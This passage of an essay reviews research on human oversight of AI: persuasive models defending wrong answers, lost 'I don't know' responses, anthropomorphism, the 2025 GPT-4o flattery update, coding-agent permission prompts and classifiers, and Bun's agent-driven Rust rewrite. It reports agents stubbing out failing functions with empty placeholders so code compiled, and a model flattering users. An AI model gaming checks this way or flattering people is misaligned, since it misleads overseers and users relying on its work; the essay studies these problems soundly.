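So people adjusted their trust in the AI more than their trust in a person, perhaps because they expect a machine to behave more consistently. Human advisers with a good record may also have gained less trust because they explained themselves badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements (one said Mount Everest is less than a mile tall) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

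These advisers were ordinary participants, not experts. The researchers randomly assigned the answers that advisers had to defend, so advisers argued against their own original answer about half the time. Their typical message was also a quarter as long as the AI's. A physics teacher might have matched GPT-5. The experiment therefore shows that people followed a fluent model more than an amateur, which is often sensible.

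### A model instructed to persuade

Ordinary chatbots make most of their mistakes by accident, usually have no instructions to defend an answer chosen in advance, and may abandon a wrong answer when the user objects. Even in these experiments, the model gave in during 8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to defend a wrong answer, and it rarely persuaded anyone in those conversations. Participants also earned nothing for being right. The percentages are therefore probably higher than they would be for people using a chatbot for their own purposes.

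But feedback made a difference even without a persuasive model. In Experiment 3, half the participants had no conversation and saw only one line that named an answer as correct, without reasons. With feedback, 25% switched to the answer from a helpful source and 6% to the answer from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People followed the single line much less than the conversation, but in both cases they needed feedback to tell a helpful source from an unhelpful one.

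### Answers in place of "I don't know"

Jones and colleagues made participants choose between two answers, but outside the laboratory people can also say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which the 3,132 participants had that option. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

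In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the study with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. This time, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with it.

In Study 2, the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available. Guessing instead of declining doesn't by itself reduce the number of right answers, so people must have accepted the model's wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9. If we read those numbers as percentages, confidence was close to accuracy without AI and far above it with AI.

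Three of the studies also paid some participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| With AI available | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Right answers, unpaid | Right answers, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

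Paying people made them consult the model less often and get more answers right, but they still did worse than people without AI, who got 27% to 33% right when paid. In Study 2, paid participants would have lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline questions, but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies.

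Study 4 displayed the model's answer automatically, as search engines now often do. Without payment, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect occurs even when people don't seek the advice.

The questions were meant to produce wrong answers from one particular model. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them. All three got the hardest question wrong, which was about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often answered the others correctly. Someone who accepted every answer from one of these models would probably have done better than the people who worked alone. The study shows what people do when the AI is wrong, but not whether the drop in "I don't know" answers would be as large if the AI were usually right.

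Marcoccia and colleagues compare their results with experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI gave right or wrong answers. By their account, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". In the film studies, paying people a few cents was enough to make some of them ignore the model, which suggests that people do not stop thinking for themselves as completely as the phrase implies.

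### How people work with planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 people, recruited from two universities, who did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. They also planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice. One error in the summary was that sneezing flushes out cells, rather than particulates as in the article.

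In the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted less, edited what they pasted, and tended to read the task carefully before consulting the chatbot. One of them later reported having "a rough outline in my mind".

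These are correlations, and one is almost automatic, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph pastes its errors too. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. But in the article task, some participants left errors in even though they had the original text and could have found every error by comparing it with the summary.

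In the ranking task, a few people hesitated for a long time, asked the chatbot a question and then accepted its answer. The evidence for this pattern comes from only nine people. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it for reasons could only produce more false information, much as Schwartz got more false information when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

The people who hesitated seem to have doubted the answer without checking it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that researchers should separately measure skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but only six examine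 verification and only two examine skepticism. So when a study finds that people accepted a wrong answer, we often can't tell whether they suspected nothing, didn't bother to check, or checked and missed the error.

Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service assistant or a hospital's medical adviser. Customers may reasonably assume that the organisation vouches for the answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Few studies have directly examined how people use such chatbots, and it is unclear whether a company's name makes customers check the answers less.

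The review also describes a trial in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when working alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than people using whatever sources they normally would. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but the trial is still a reason not to judge a human and an AI together by the AI's test score, because the person also has to describe the problem properly and recognise the useful part of the reply.

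### Learning where a system fails

A user who knows that a system is wrong one time in ten still needs to know which tasks it gets wrong. Difficulty is a fair guide to people's mistakes, since someone who can solve an equation can usually count the letters in a word. But language models can fail at the easy task and succeed at the hard one. Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

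In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI tool's errors on easy and hard tasks affect people's willingness to use it. The 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and saw whether each attempt succeeded. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

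People who had seen the tool make one error in ten bid 27 cents on average for a chance to use it, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20, so people had apparently learned something from the errors, but not enough. The calculation is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. People who saw the tool do well also bid much less than it seemed to be worth, so poor calibration can mean relying too little as well as too much.

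Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool look unpredictable. The bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, too small a difference to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that people accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. People also accept calculators, whose abilities are unlike a person's because they excel at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation.

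This gives the tool argument some support, but the experiment made learning unusually easy. The diagrams came in order of difficulty, the errors were grouped at one end, and participants saw every result. A chatbot's errors may depend on an odd word in the request or on something the user cannot see.

### AI or missing feedback?

Some of these failures would occur with any source of advice. Nobody can learn how often an adviser is right without finding out how the advice turned out, and Jones and colleagues got the same result from a one-line hint as from a conversation. Their participants never learned how a language model works, but those who received feedback still adjusted their trust. This supports the claim that people can learn to operate a system without knowing how it works, provided they see the outcomes.

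People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback if the bad advice looks bad. Jones and colleagues discuss older experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which advisers estimated the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't remember the exact year of the US Constitution can still tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 lacks knowledge. In other research, people judged advisers partly by whether the advisers confidently agreed with them, which helps if the people themselves are usually right. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could make little use of either clue, because two-option questions don't allow an absurd answer and the participants had been wrong about half the questions they discussed in the early conversations. A user who knows a subject fairly well probably has more clues than they did.

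Giving good arguments for wrong answers seems more characteristic of a language model. In Experiment 3, 42% of participants switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. In the last conversation of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. The AI's figures were 78% and 63%, though its smaller gap could be due to chance. The human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a wrong answer that they had originally rejected. People seem to find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false, but GPT-5 had no such trouble and never gave in during 702 conversations.

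In the conversations with AI advisers, participants were also more likely to end up agreeing with the model when it flattered them in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused the agreement.

Fluent argument makes a wrong answer harder to recognise when it appears, and without feedback the user doesn't find out later. How much feedback people get depends mostly on what they use the system for. Someone who asks for directions or a recipe will soon know if the answer was bad. Advice on diet or investments may take years to prove wrong, and even then other causes could explain the result. Someone who asks about history may never learn that the answer was wrong.

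### When errors become rare

Most of these experiments used advisers that were wrong far more often than a good model is today. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that better systems can make the problem worse, because people become complacent, as they do with assisted driving, and miss the errors that remain. The essay contains no data. Stein also grants that checking less is often efficient, since verifying an answer can take longer than producing it.

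Whether improvement does harm depends on how quickly people stop checking. The figures below are invented.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors the user catches | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 6% | 10% | 54 |
| 2% | 0% | 20 |

A modest improvement in a model can leave users slightly worse off if they respond by checking its answers less. After a large improvement, a user who checks nothing accepts fewer errors than a fairly careful user did before. This is a strong argument for better models, and it weakens Stein's conclusion. But people who trust a system more may use it for more serious matters, where an error does more harm.

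Rare errors are also harder to learn from. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and its user finds out whether an answer was right for one answer in ten. The user will discover an error about once in 500 answers. At ten answers a day, that is once every 50 days, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

In such conditions, accepting the answer is often rational, even when it turns out to be wrong. In Experiment 3, some participants received feedback and had just seen a helpful adviser be right four times out of four. Two-thirds of them then gave up a right answer on its advice. A simple way to estimate the adviser's reliability from so short a record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives five in six. By that estimate, the adviser was more reliable than the participants, whose own very confident answers were right only 55% of the time.

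Someone who answers 1,200 questions with great confidence gets 660 right and 540 wrong. If the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs, it wrongly disagrees with a sixth of the right answers, or 110, and correctly disagrees with five-sixths of the wrong ones, or 450. When the two disagree, the adviser is therefore right in 450 cases out of 560, or 80%. Switching was a good policy, and it failed because the researchers had arranged for the adviser to be wrong that time. For an adviser that has made four errors out of four, the same calculation gives a 14% chance of being right when it disagrees, so the 21% who followed the unhelpful adviser were making a mistake.

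The people in the film studies also acted fairly sensibly given what they believed. Under the payment rule, answering pays off whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they had been right 73.5% of the time, they would have gained nearly 5 cents per question. They lost money because they trusted the model too much on questions of this kind, and nobody had told them how often it got such questions wrong.

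Someone who can't afford a wrong answer still has to look it up, however good the adviser's record is.

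## Chatbots treated as persons

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword in each sentence, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the rest into a stock phrase. It might answer "I am unhappy" by asking how long the person had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while seeming to know almost nothing about the world.

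People confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) treats ELIZA as an early sign that a few linguistic cues can create a false impression of intelligence and emotion.

Although its users could be wrong about ELIZA itself, the program had no facts to pass on, so it could hardly mislead them about tax law or medicine. Today's chatbots answer questions about both. Some critics of the tool argument claim that people treat chatbots as persons and therefore oversee them worse than they oversee drills and cars.

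People also personify ordinary machines such as cars, but this doesn't affect how they drive. They name their cars and plead with them on cold mornings. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) mention a product manager who saw personalities in car headlights. A driver who names the car still reads the speedometer just as any other driver does.

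The objection is weaker for self-driving cars. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites studies in which people trusted autonomous vehicles more if they had a name, a gender or a voice, none of which affected how well the vehicles drove. Someone who lets a car drive itself must decide how far to trust it, and a pleasant voice can influence that decision.

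### What conversation adds

A chatbot's manner comes through in the same sentences whose content people have to judge. People judge a statement partly by how the speaker says it, and this often works when the speaker is human. Suppose a colleague answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. She sounds sure of 64 of her right answers but only 6 of her 20 wrong ones, so when she sounds sure, she is right 64 times out of 70, or 91%.

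Now suppose a chatbot also gets 80 of the 100 questions right, but its answers sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong, so its confident answers are right only 80% of the time. Someone who reads its tone the way they read the colleague's will expect about 9 errors in 100 confident answers but get 20.

Workers described this problem in seven focus groups that Díaz and colleagues, all from Google, held with 30 US tech workers in October and November 2023. One content manager found a chatbot intuitive because "it just answers like a person", but said this also made errors harder to detect, since a careless reader will act on an answer that sounds good. The same person described a sensible-sounding suggestion for a blog article on how to clean a microwave's filter, but said these filters can't be cleaned and have to be thrown away. An engineer had received a Linux command that would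 have been dangerous to run, and thought the system's human manner was misleading.

Neither of them had mistaken the chatbot for a person, so reminding the content manager that it was a machine would not have helped. Díaz and colleagues therefore distinguish humanlikeness, meaning design features that imitate people, from anthropomorphism, their word for users personifying a system. People see a personality in a car's headlights, though nobody designs them to have one. Conversely, fluent writing can keep a reader from noticing an error even if the reader has never imagined a mind behind it.

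The focus groups provide only impressions from the first year of ChatGPT. Only four of the 30 participants worked on training models, and nobody counted how many errors they missed. The groups also used "humanlike" for very different things, including convincing forged identity documents, which involve no conversation.

People can also know that a system has no mind and still treat it as if it had one, as Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have done. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems lacked them. Users did so most reliably when a system produced language and responded to their input, as chatbots constantly do and drills do not.

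### What people call AI

If people thought of AI as a tool, they might be less inclined to personify it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). About 10% chose a tool, such as a calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife. Another 10% chose a brain, and 9% a search engine. The share who chose a tool did not change significantly. Comparisons with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while comparisons with a computer or a search engine became less common.

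The researchers used a language model to estimate how humanlike each comparison was. They counted "AI is a teacher" as humanlike because "he is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". By this measure, humanlike comparisons increased by 34% over the period. Implied warmth rose by 41%, and implied competence fell by 8%. The measure of humanlikeness is clever but crude, since a participant who compared AI to a professor "because it always has the answer" may have meant that it knows a lot, not that it has a mind.

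People who used warm, competent or humanlike metaphors for AI tended to trust it more, though humanlikeness predicted trust less strongly than warmth or competence did. Demographic details, date and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. Women and non-binary people used more humanlike metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so personification and trust don't always go together. Cheng and colleagues note that their survey can't show whether a metaphor changes anyone's behaviour, but they suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god.

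People may call AI a tool and still describe it as acting. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, analysed 366 titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education. Abstracts that mainly presented AI as a tool linked it to verbs of action about 119 times per 100 abstracts, compared with 88 for those that presented it as a conversation partner and 75 for those that presented it as infrastructure. Poudyal explains that descriptions of tools tend to list what the tools can do. No sentence in the collection explicitly made AI responsible for anything.

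Making AI the subject of a sentence is weak evidence that a writer treats it as a person, because "the drill makes a hole" also has a tool as its subject. But readers know that somebody is holding the drill. "AI evaluates the essay" leaves unclear who chose the criteria and who will notice if the mark is wrong, even if the writer calls the AI a tool in the next sentence.

### Whether beliefs about a mind change reliance

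In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and emphasised the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

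Participants then rated, on a 7-point scale, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave emotional capacities an average of 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. For cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. A few minutes of video therefore changed what people believed about a model's mind, although ratings for emotions stayed near the bottom of the scale.

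The companion video did not make people trust the models more. Its viewers' trust in the output averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the tool video, and the other groups fell in between. The tool video also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, although they had not practised. They rated their confidence at 5.39, compared with 4.70 for people who had seen no video. Teaching people that AI is a tool could therefore make them more confident without making them any better at using it.

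In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to some of a new group of 604 people. They gave everyone in the group eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One answer included both the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving there was completely banned. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to accept contradictory answers.

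This counts slightly against premise 2 of the tool argument, which holds that operating knowledge is enough. A brief explanation of the mechanism seems to have made people more alert, much as a story about how a control panel worked helped people operate it in Kieras and Bovair's experiment. The extra caution could not improve scores on average, because the contradictory answers were right as often as wrong. Caution would help outside the experiment if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong, but many plausible errors contain no contradiction.

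Colombatto and colleagues measured 410 US participants' existing beliefs about how likely ChatGPT was to have conscious experiences, and 57% allowed at least some possibility. Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices they were shown actually came from earlier participants.

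People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. People who credited ChatGPT with more capacity for emotions such as fear and happiness took its advice somewhat less often, while those who considered it more intelligent were much more likely to follow it. This makes sense, since a capacity for emotion doesn't help with questions such as how the populations of Colombia and Germany compare.

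In the same study, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow more of its advice in the task. Surveys that measure only reported trust, including the one on metaphors, may therefore overstate how much personification affects reliance.

Colombatto and colleagues did not manipulate these beliefs about whether the system has a mind, so their results are only correlations. The advice was a single line with no conversational manner, so the experiment provides very little evidence about the effect of a warm or fluent reply. They cite other research in which people were slower to lower their trust in a humanlike system after seeing it make a mistake. If this holds for chatbots, a friendly manner would weaken premise 3, because users learn when a system fails partly by taking its failures seriously.

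A chatbot's manner may matter more when the subject is personal. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (roughly, appearing to understand what the user is thinking) predicted how humanlike people found a model and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness. These effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice than for factual ones. Users often can't look up whether advice about a marriage is right, as they could with a population figure, so they have little besides the chatbot's manner to judge it by.

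In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and could share chat transcripts. They valued the AI's speed and constant availability. Volpato and colleagues conclude that personalised, positive and persuasive language helped build trust and seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. They also found that users had nuanced ideas about AI and knew that they controlled the conversation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what a plainer style would have changed.

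A chatbot's persuasive manner doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the AI was more sycophantic than the human advisers, but people's final donation decisions were the same whether they got AI advice, human advice or none.

The evidence indicates that believing a chatbot is intelligent makes people accept more of its factual answers, while believing it has feelings does not seem to. Fluent, confident replies encourage the belief that it is intelligent, so a user can avoid personifying a chatbot and still misjudge it.

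### When ChatGPT became a flatterer

Developers can change a chatbot's manner without telling its users, as happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon began posting replies in which the chatbot praised bad ideas and endorsed risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, within days of its release.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

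Flattery harms oversight because it makes a chatbot's agreement useless as evidence. Suppose someone is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions and consults a friend who is also right 60% of the time. If the friend independently reaches the same answer, the probability that they are both right is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. If a chatbot agrees with whatever the user has written, the probability that the user is right stays at 60%, but the user will probably feel more certain, particularly if the reply also praises the question.

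Users could learn to discount praise from a system that always flattered. But people who had used ChatGPT for months had learned how an earlier version behaved, and the update made some of that knowledge outdated. The thumbs-up ratings were also the wrong kind of feedback, since they recorded whether people liked a reply, not whether it was right.

Yet the incident also gives the tool argument some support. Users noticed the fault within days without knowing anything about training signals, and OpenAI reversed it for everyone far faster than Tesla could arrange a recall. But users noticed because the flattery was so crude. A model that agreed with them only slightly too often would be much harder to catch, because each reply on its own would look reasonable.

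### What developers can set

Developers shape a model's manner mainly through training and standing instructions. During training, people or other models compare possible replies, and the preferred kind becomes more likely. Developers can also write standing instructions that the model processes before each conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that set out each company's aims. They cover at least three things that matter for oversight.

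First, both documents ask for replies that convey how sure the model is. In the invented example, this would restore the clue that the colleague's hesitation provided, but only if wrong answers are worded hesitantly more often than right ones. If every answer carries a warning, the user can't use the warnings to decide which answers to check.

Both companies also want their models to disagree with users when there is good reason to. The Model Spec tells models not to flatter people or simply agree with them, and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks its model Claude to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update. Published rules tell users what the developer intends, but someone still has to test whether the model follows them.

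Developers can also decide what a model outputs about itself. A chatbot that claims to remember a childhood or to have enjoyed a restaurant misleads users about where its advice comes from. OpenAI does not want its models to pretend to be human, and under the 2025 version of its Model Spec, they should not confidently claim or deny being conscious. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude from denying that it is an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, and treats whether Claude is conscious as an open question.

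Smaller habits can also make chatbots seem human. Workers in the study by Díaz and colleagues mentioned apologies as an example, and the researchers note that Anthropic deliberately chose not to have Claude apologise. Removing apologies makes users less likely to imagine remorse, but it does not address the more serious problem, described by Passi and colleagues, of models dropping a correct answer as soon as someone questions it.

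### Should a chatbot present itself as a tool?

Some researchers want chatbots to make clear that they are tools and not, in Altman's word, creatures. In *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026), Islam calls on designers to reduce humanlike cues. He accepts that a chatbot can feel like a friend and that some philosophical traditions help explain why. For Epicurus, a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear, and in Confucian ethics, consistent conduct is the main evidence of goodwill. But Islam argues that real friendship requires a moral agent with consciousness, intentions and accountability, and that generative AI has none of these.

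Islam also proposes teaching the public how language models choose each piece of text, so that people become less attached to them. The video experiment gives a reason to doubt that this would work. The machine video explained how models generate text, but it did not noticeably reduce the mental capacities people attributed to them, compared with no video. There was little room for a reduction, though, because most participants already thought models had almost no emotions. People who have become attached to a chatbot might respond differently.

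So and colleagues place much of the blame on the chat window, which looks like the apps people use to text their friends, with turn-taking and artificial pauses for "thinking". In January 2026 Claude's screen carried a notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes, but in the smallest type on the page. The researchers want interfaces to emphasise the differences between models and people, for instance by showing the data, labour and energy behind an answer. One example is a boombox that uses a language model to generate music for a dancer. People are more likely to see the boombox as an object than as a companion. These are design ideas, and So and colleagues do not test whether they help users notice errors.

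Others object that calling a chatbot a tool assumes too much. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that people who wrongly attribute mental states to a model may trust it or invest in it when they shouldn't, but does not rule out that some of these attributions are correct. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes Claude as a new kind of entity and asks it not to assume that human or fictional models fit its case. On this view, training a model to insist that it is a mere tool would teach it to give a confident answer to an unsettled question. Díaz and colleagues object on more practical grounds: they regard personification as a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, but note that it can also help people interact with a system and adjust their trust in it.

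Whether the model has a mind matters little for oversight. A calculator, which is not conscious, can be right about arithmetic when a person is wrong. Users cannot learn how often a chatbot is wrong by calling it a tool.

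## Coding agents supervised by people who do not read the code

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a coding agent takes actions itself. It writes and changes programs, and it can also delete files, install software and send data over the internet. Its user has to oversee these actions as well as its answers, and the agent can delete a file before the user has read anything.

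Many users of coding agents are professional programmers. Others describe the program they want in ordinary language and never look at the code, which people call vibe coding. Professionals now leave some code unread too, because agents write it faster than anyone can read it.

### What the agent asks permission for

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that runs its commands. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a web shop charges the wrong postage. The model outputs a plan, then a command to open one of the shop's files. The software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text the model is processing, and the model outputs the next command. This loop continues through edits and test runs until the model outputs a summary for the user.

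Some steps need the user's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced a new option for the company's coding agent, reports that the agent then asked by default before every file change and system command. Users could also switch these requests off. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

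In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A classifier, a separate automated check, now judges each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

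### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic made the change partly because users were approving 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber cited an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading.

That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. One user reads them all and rejects the five dangerous ones and 25 that are merely unnecessary. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second user will on average stop only 3% of the dangerous requests. To tell these users apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous.

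Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

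Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). The testers stopped only six of these that the classifier let through, so human approval added almost nothing.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending a change to its own product. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and someone protecting a real customer database might check more carefully. Anthropic's announcement does not include a false alarm rate, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

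Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model did the grading. Still, the two results agree, and the fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what we would expect from automation complacency.

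Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, but they were at least reading the plans. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns the user's own aims, so someone who can't tell what a system command will do can still object to a plan that includes replacing the customer database.

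### From approving to interrupting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Over three months, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

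Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, which would be a sensible way to supervise a mostly reliable agent. This seems to support premise 3 of the tool argument, that people can gain operating knowledge by practice.

But there are more ordinary explanations. Users who are asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic notes, in a passage that The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces, that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. A count of interruptions also has the same weakness as a count of approvals, because it doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

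### A million lines in 11 days

The most impressive evidence that people can supervise agents without reading everything comes from Bun, a program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript. Users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it largely in the language Zig, and it crashed and leaked memory. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) rejects many of the mistakes that cause these faults.

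Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it to Rust. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, for about $165,000 at list prices.

He first spent about three hours with Claude working on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

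Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the agents' instructions. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. They also began adding long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

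The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take about 315 working days. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests instead. Each test runs part of Bun and compares the result with the expected one. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that none were skipped.

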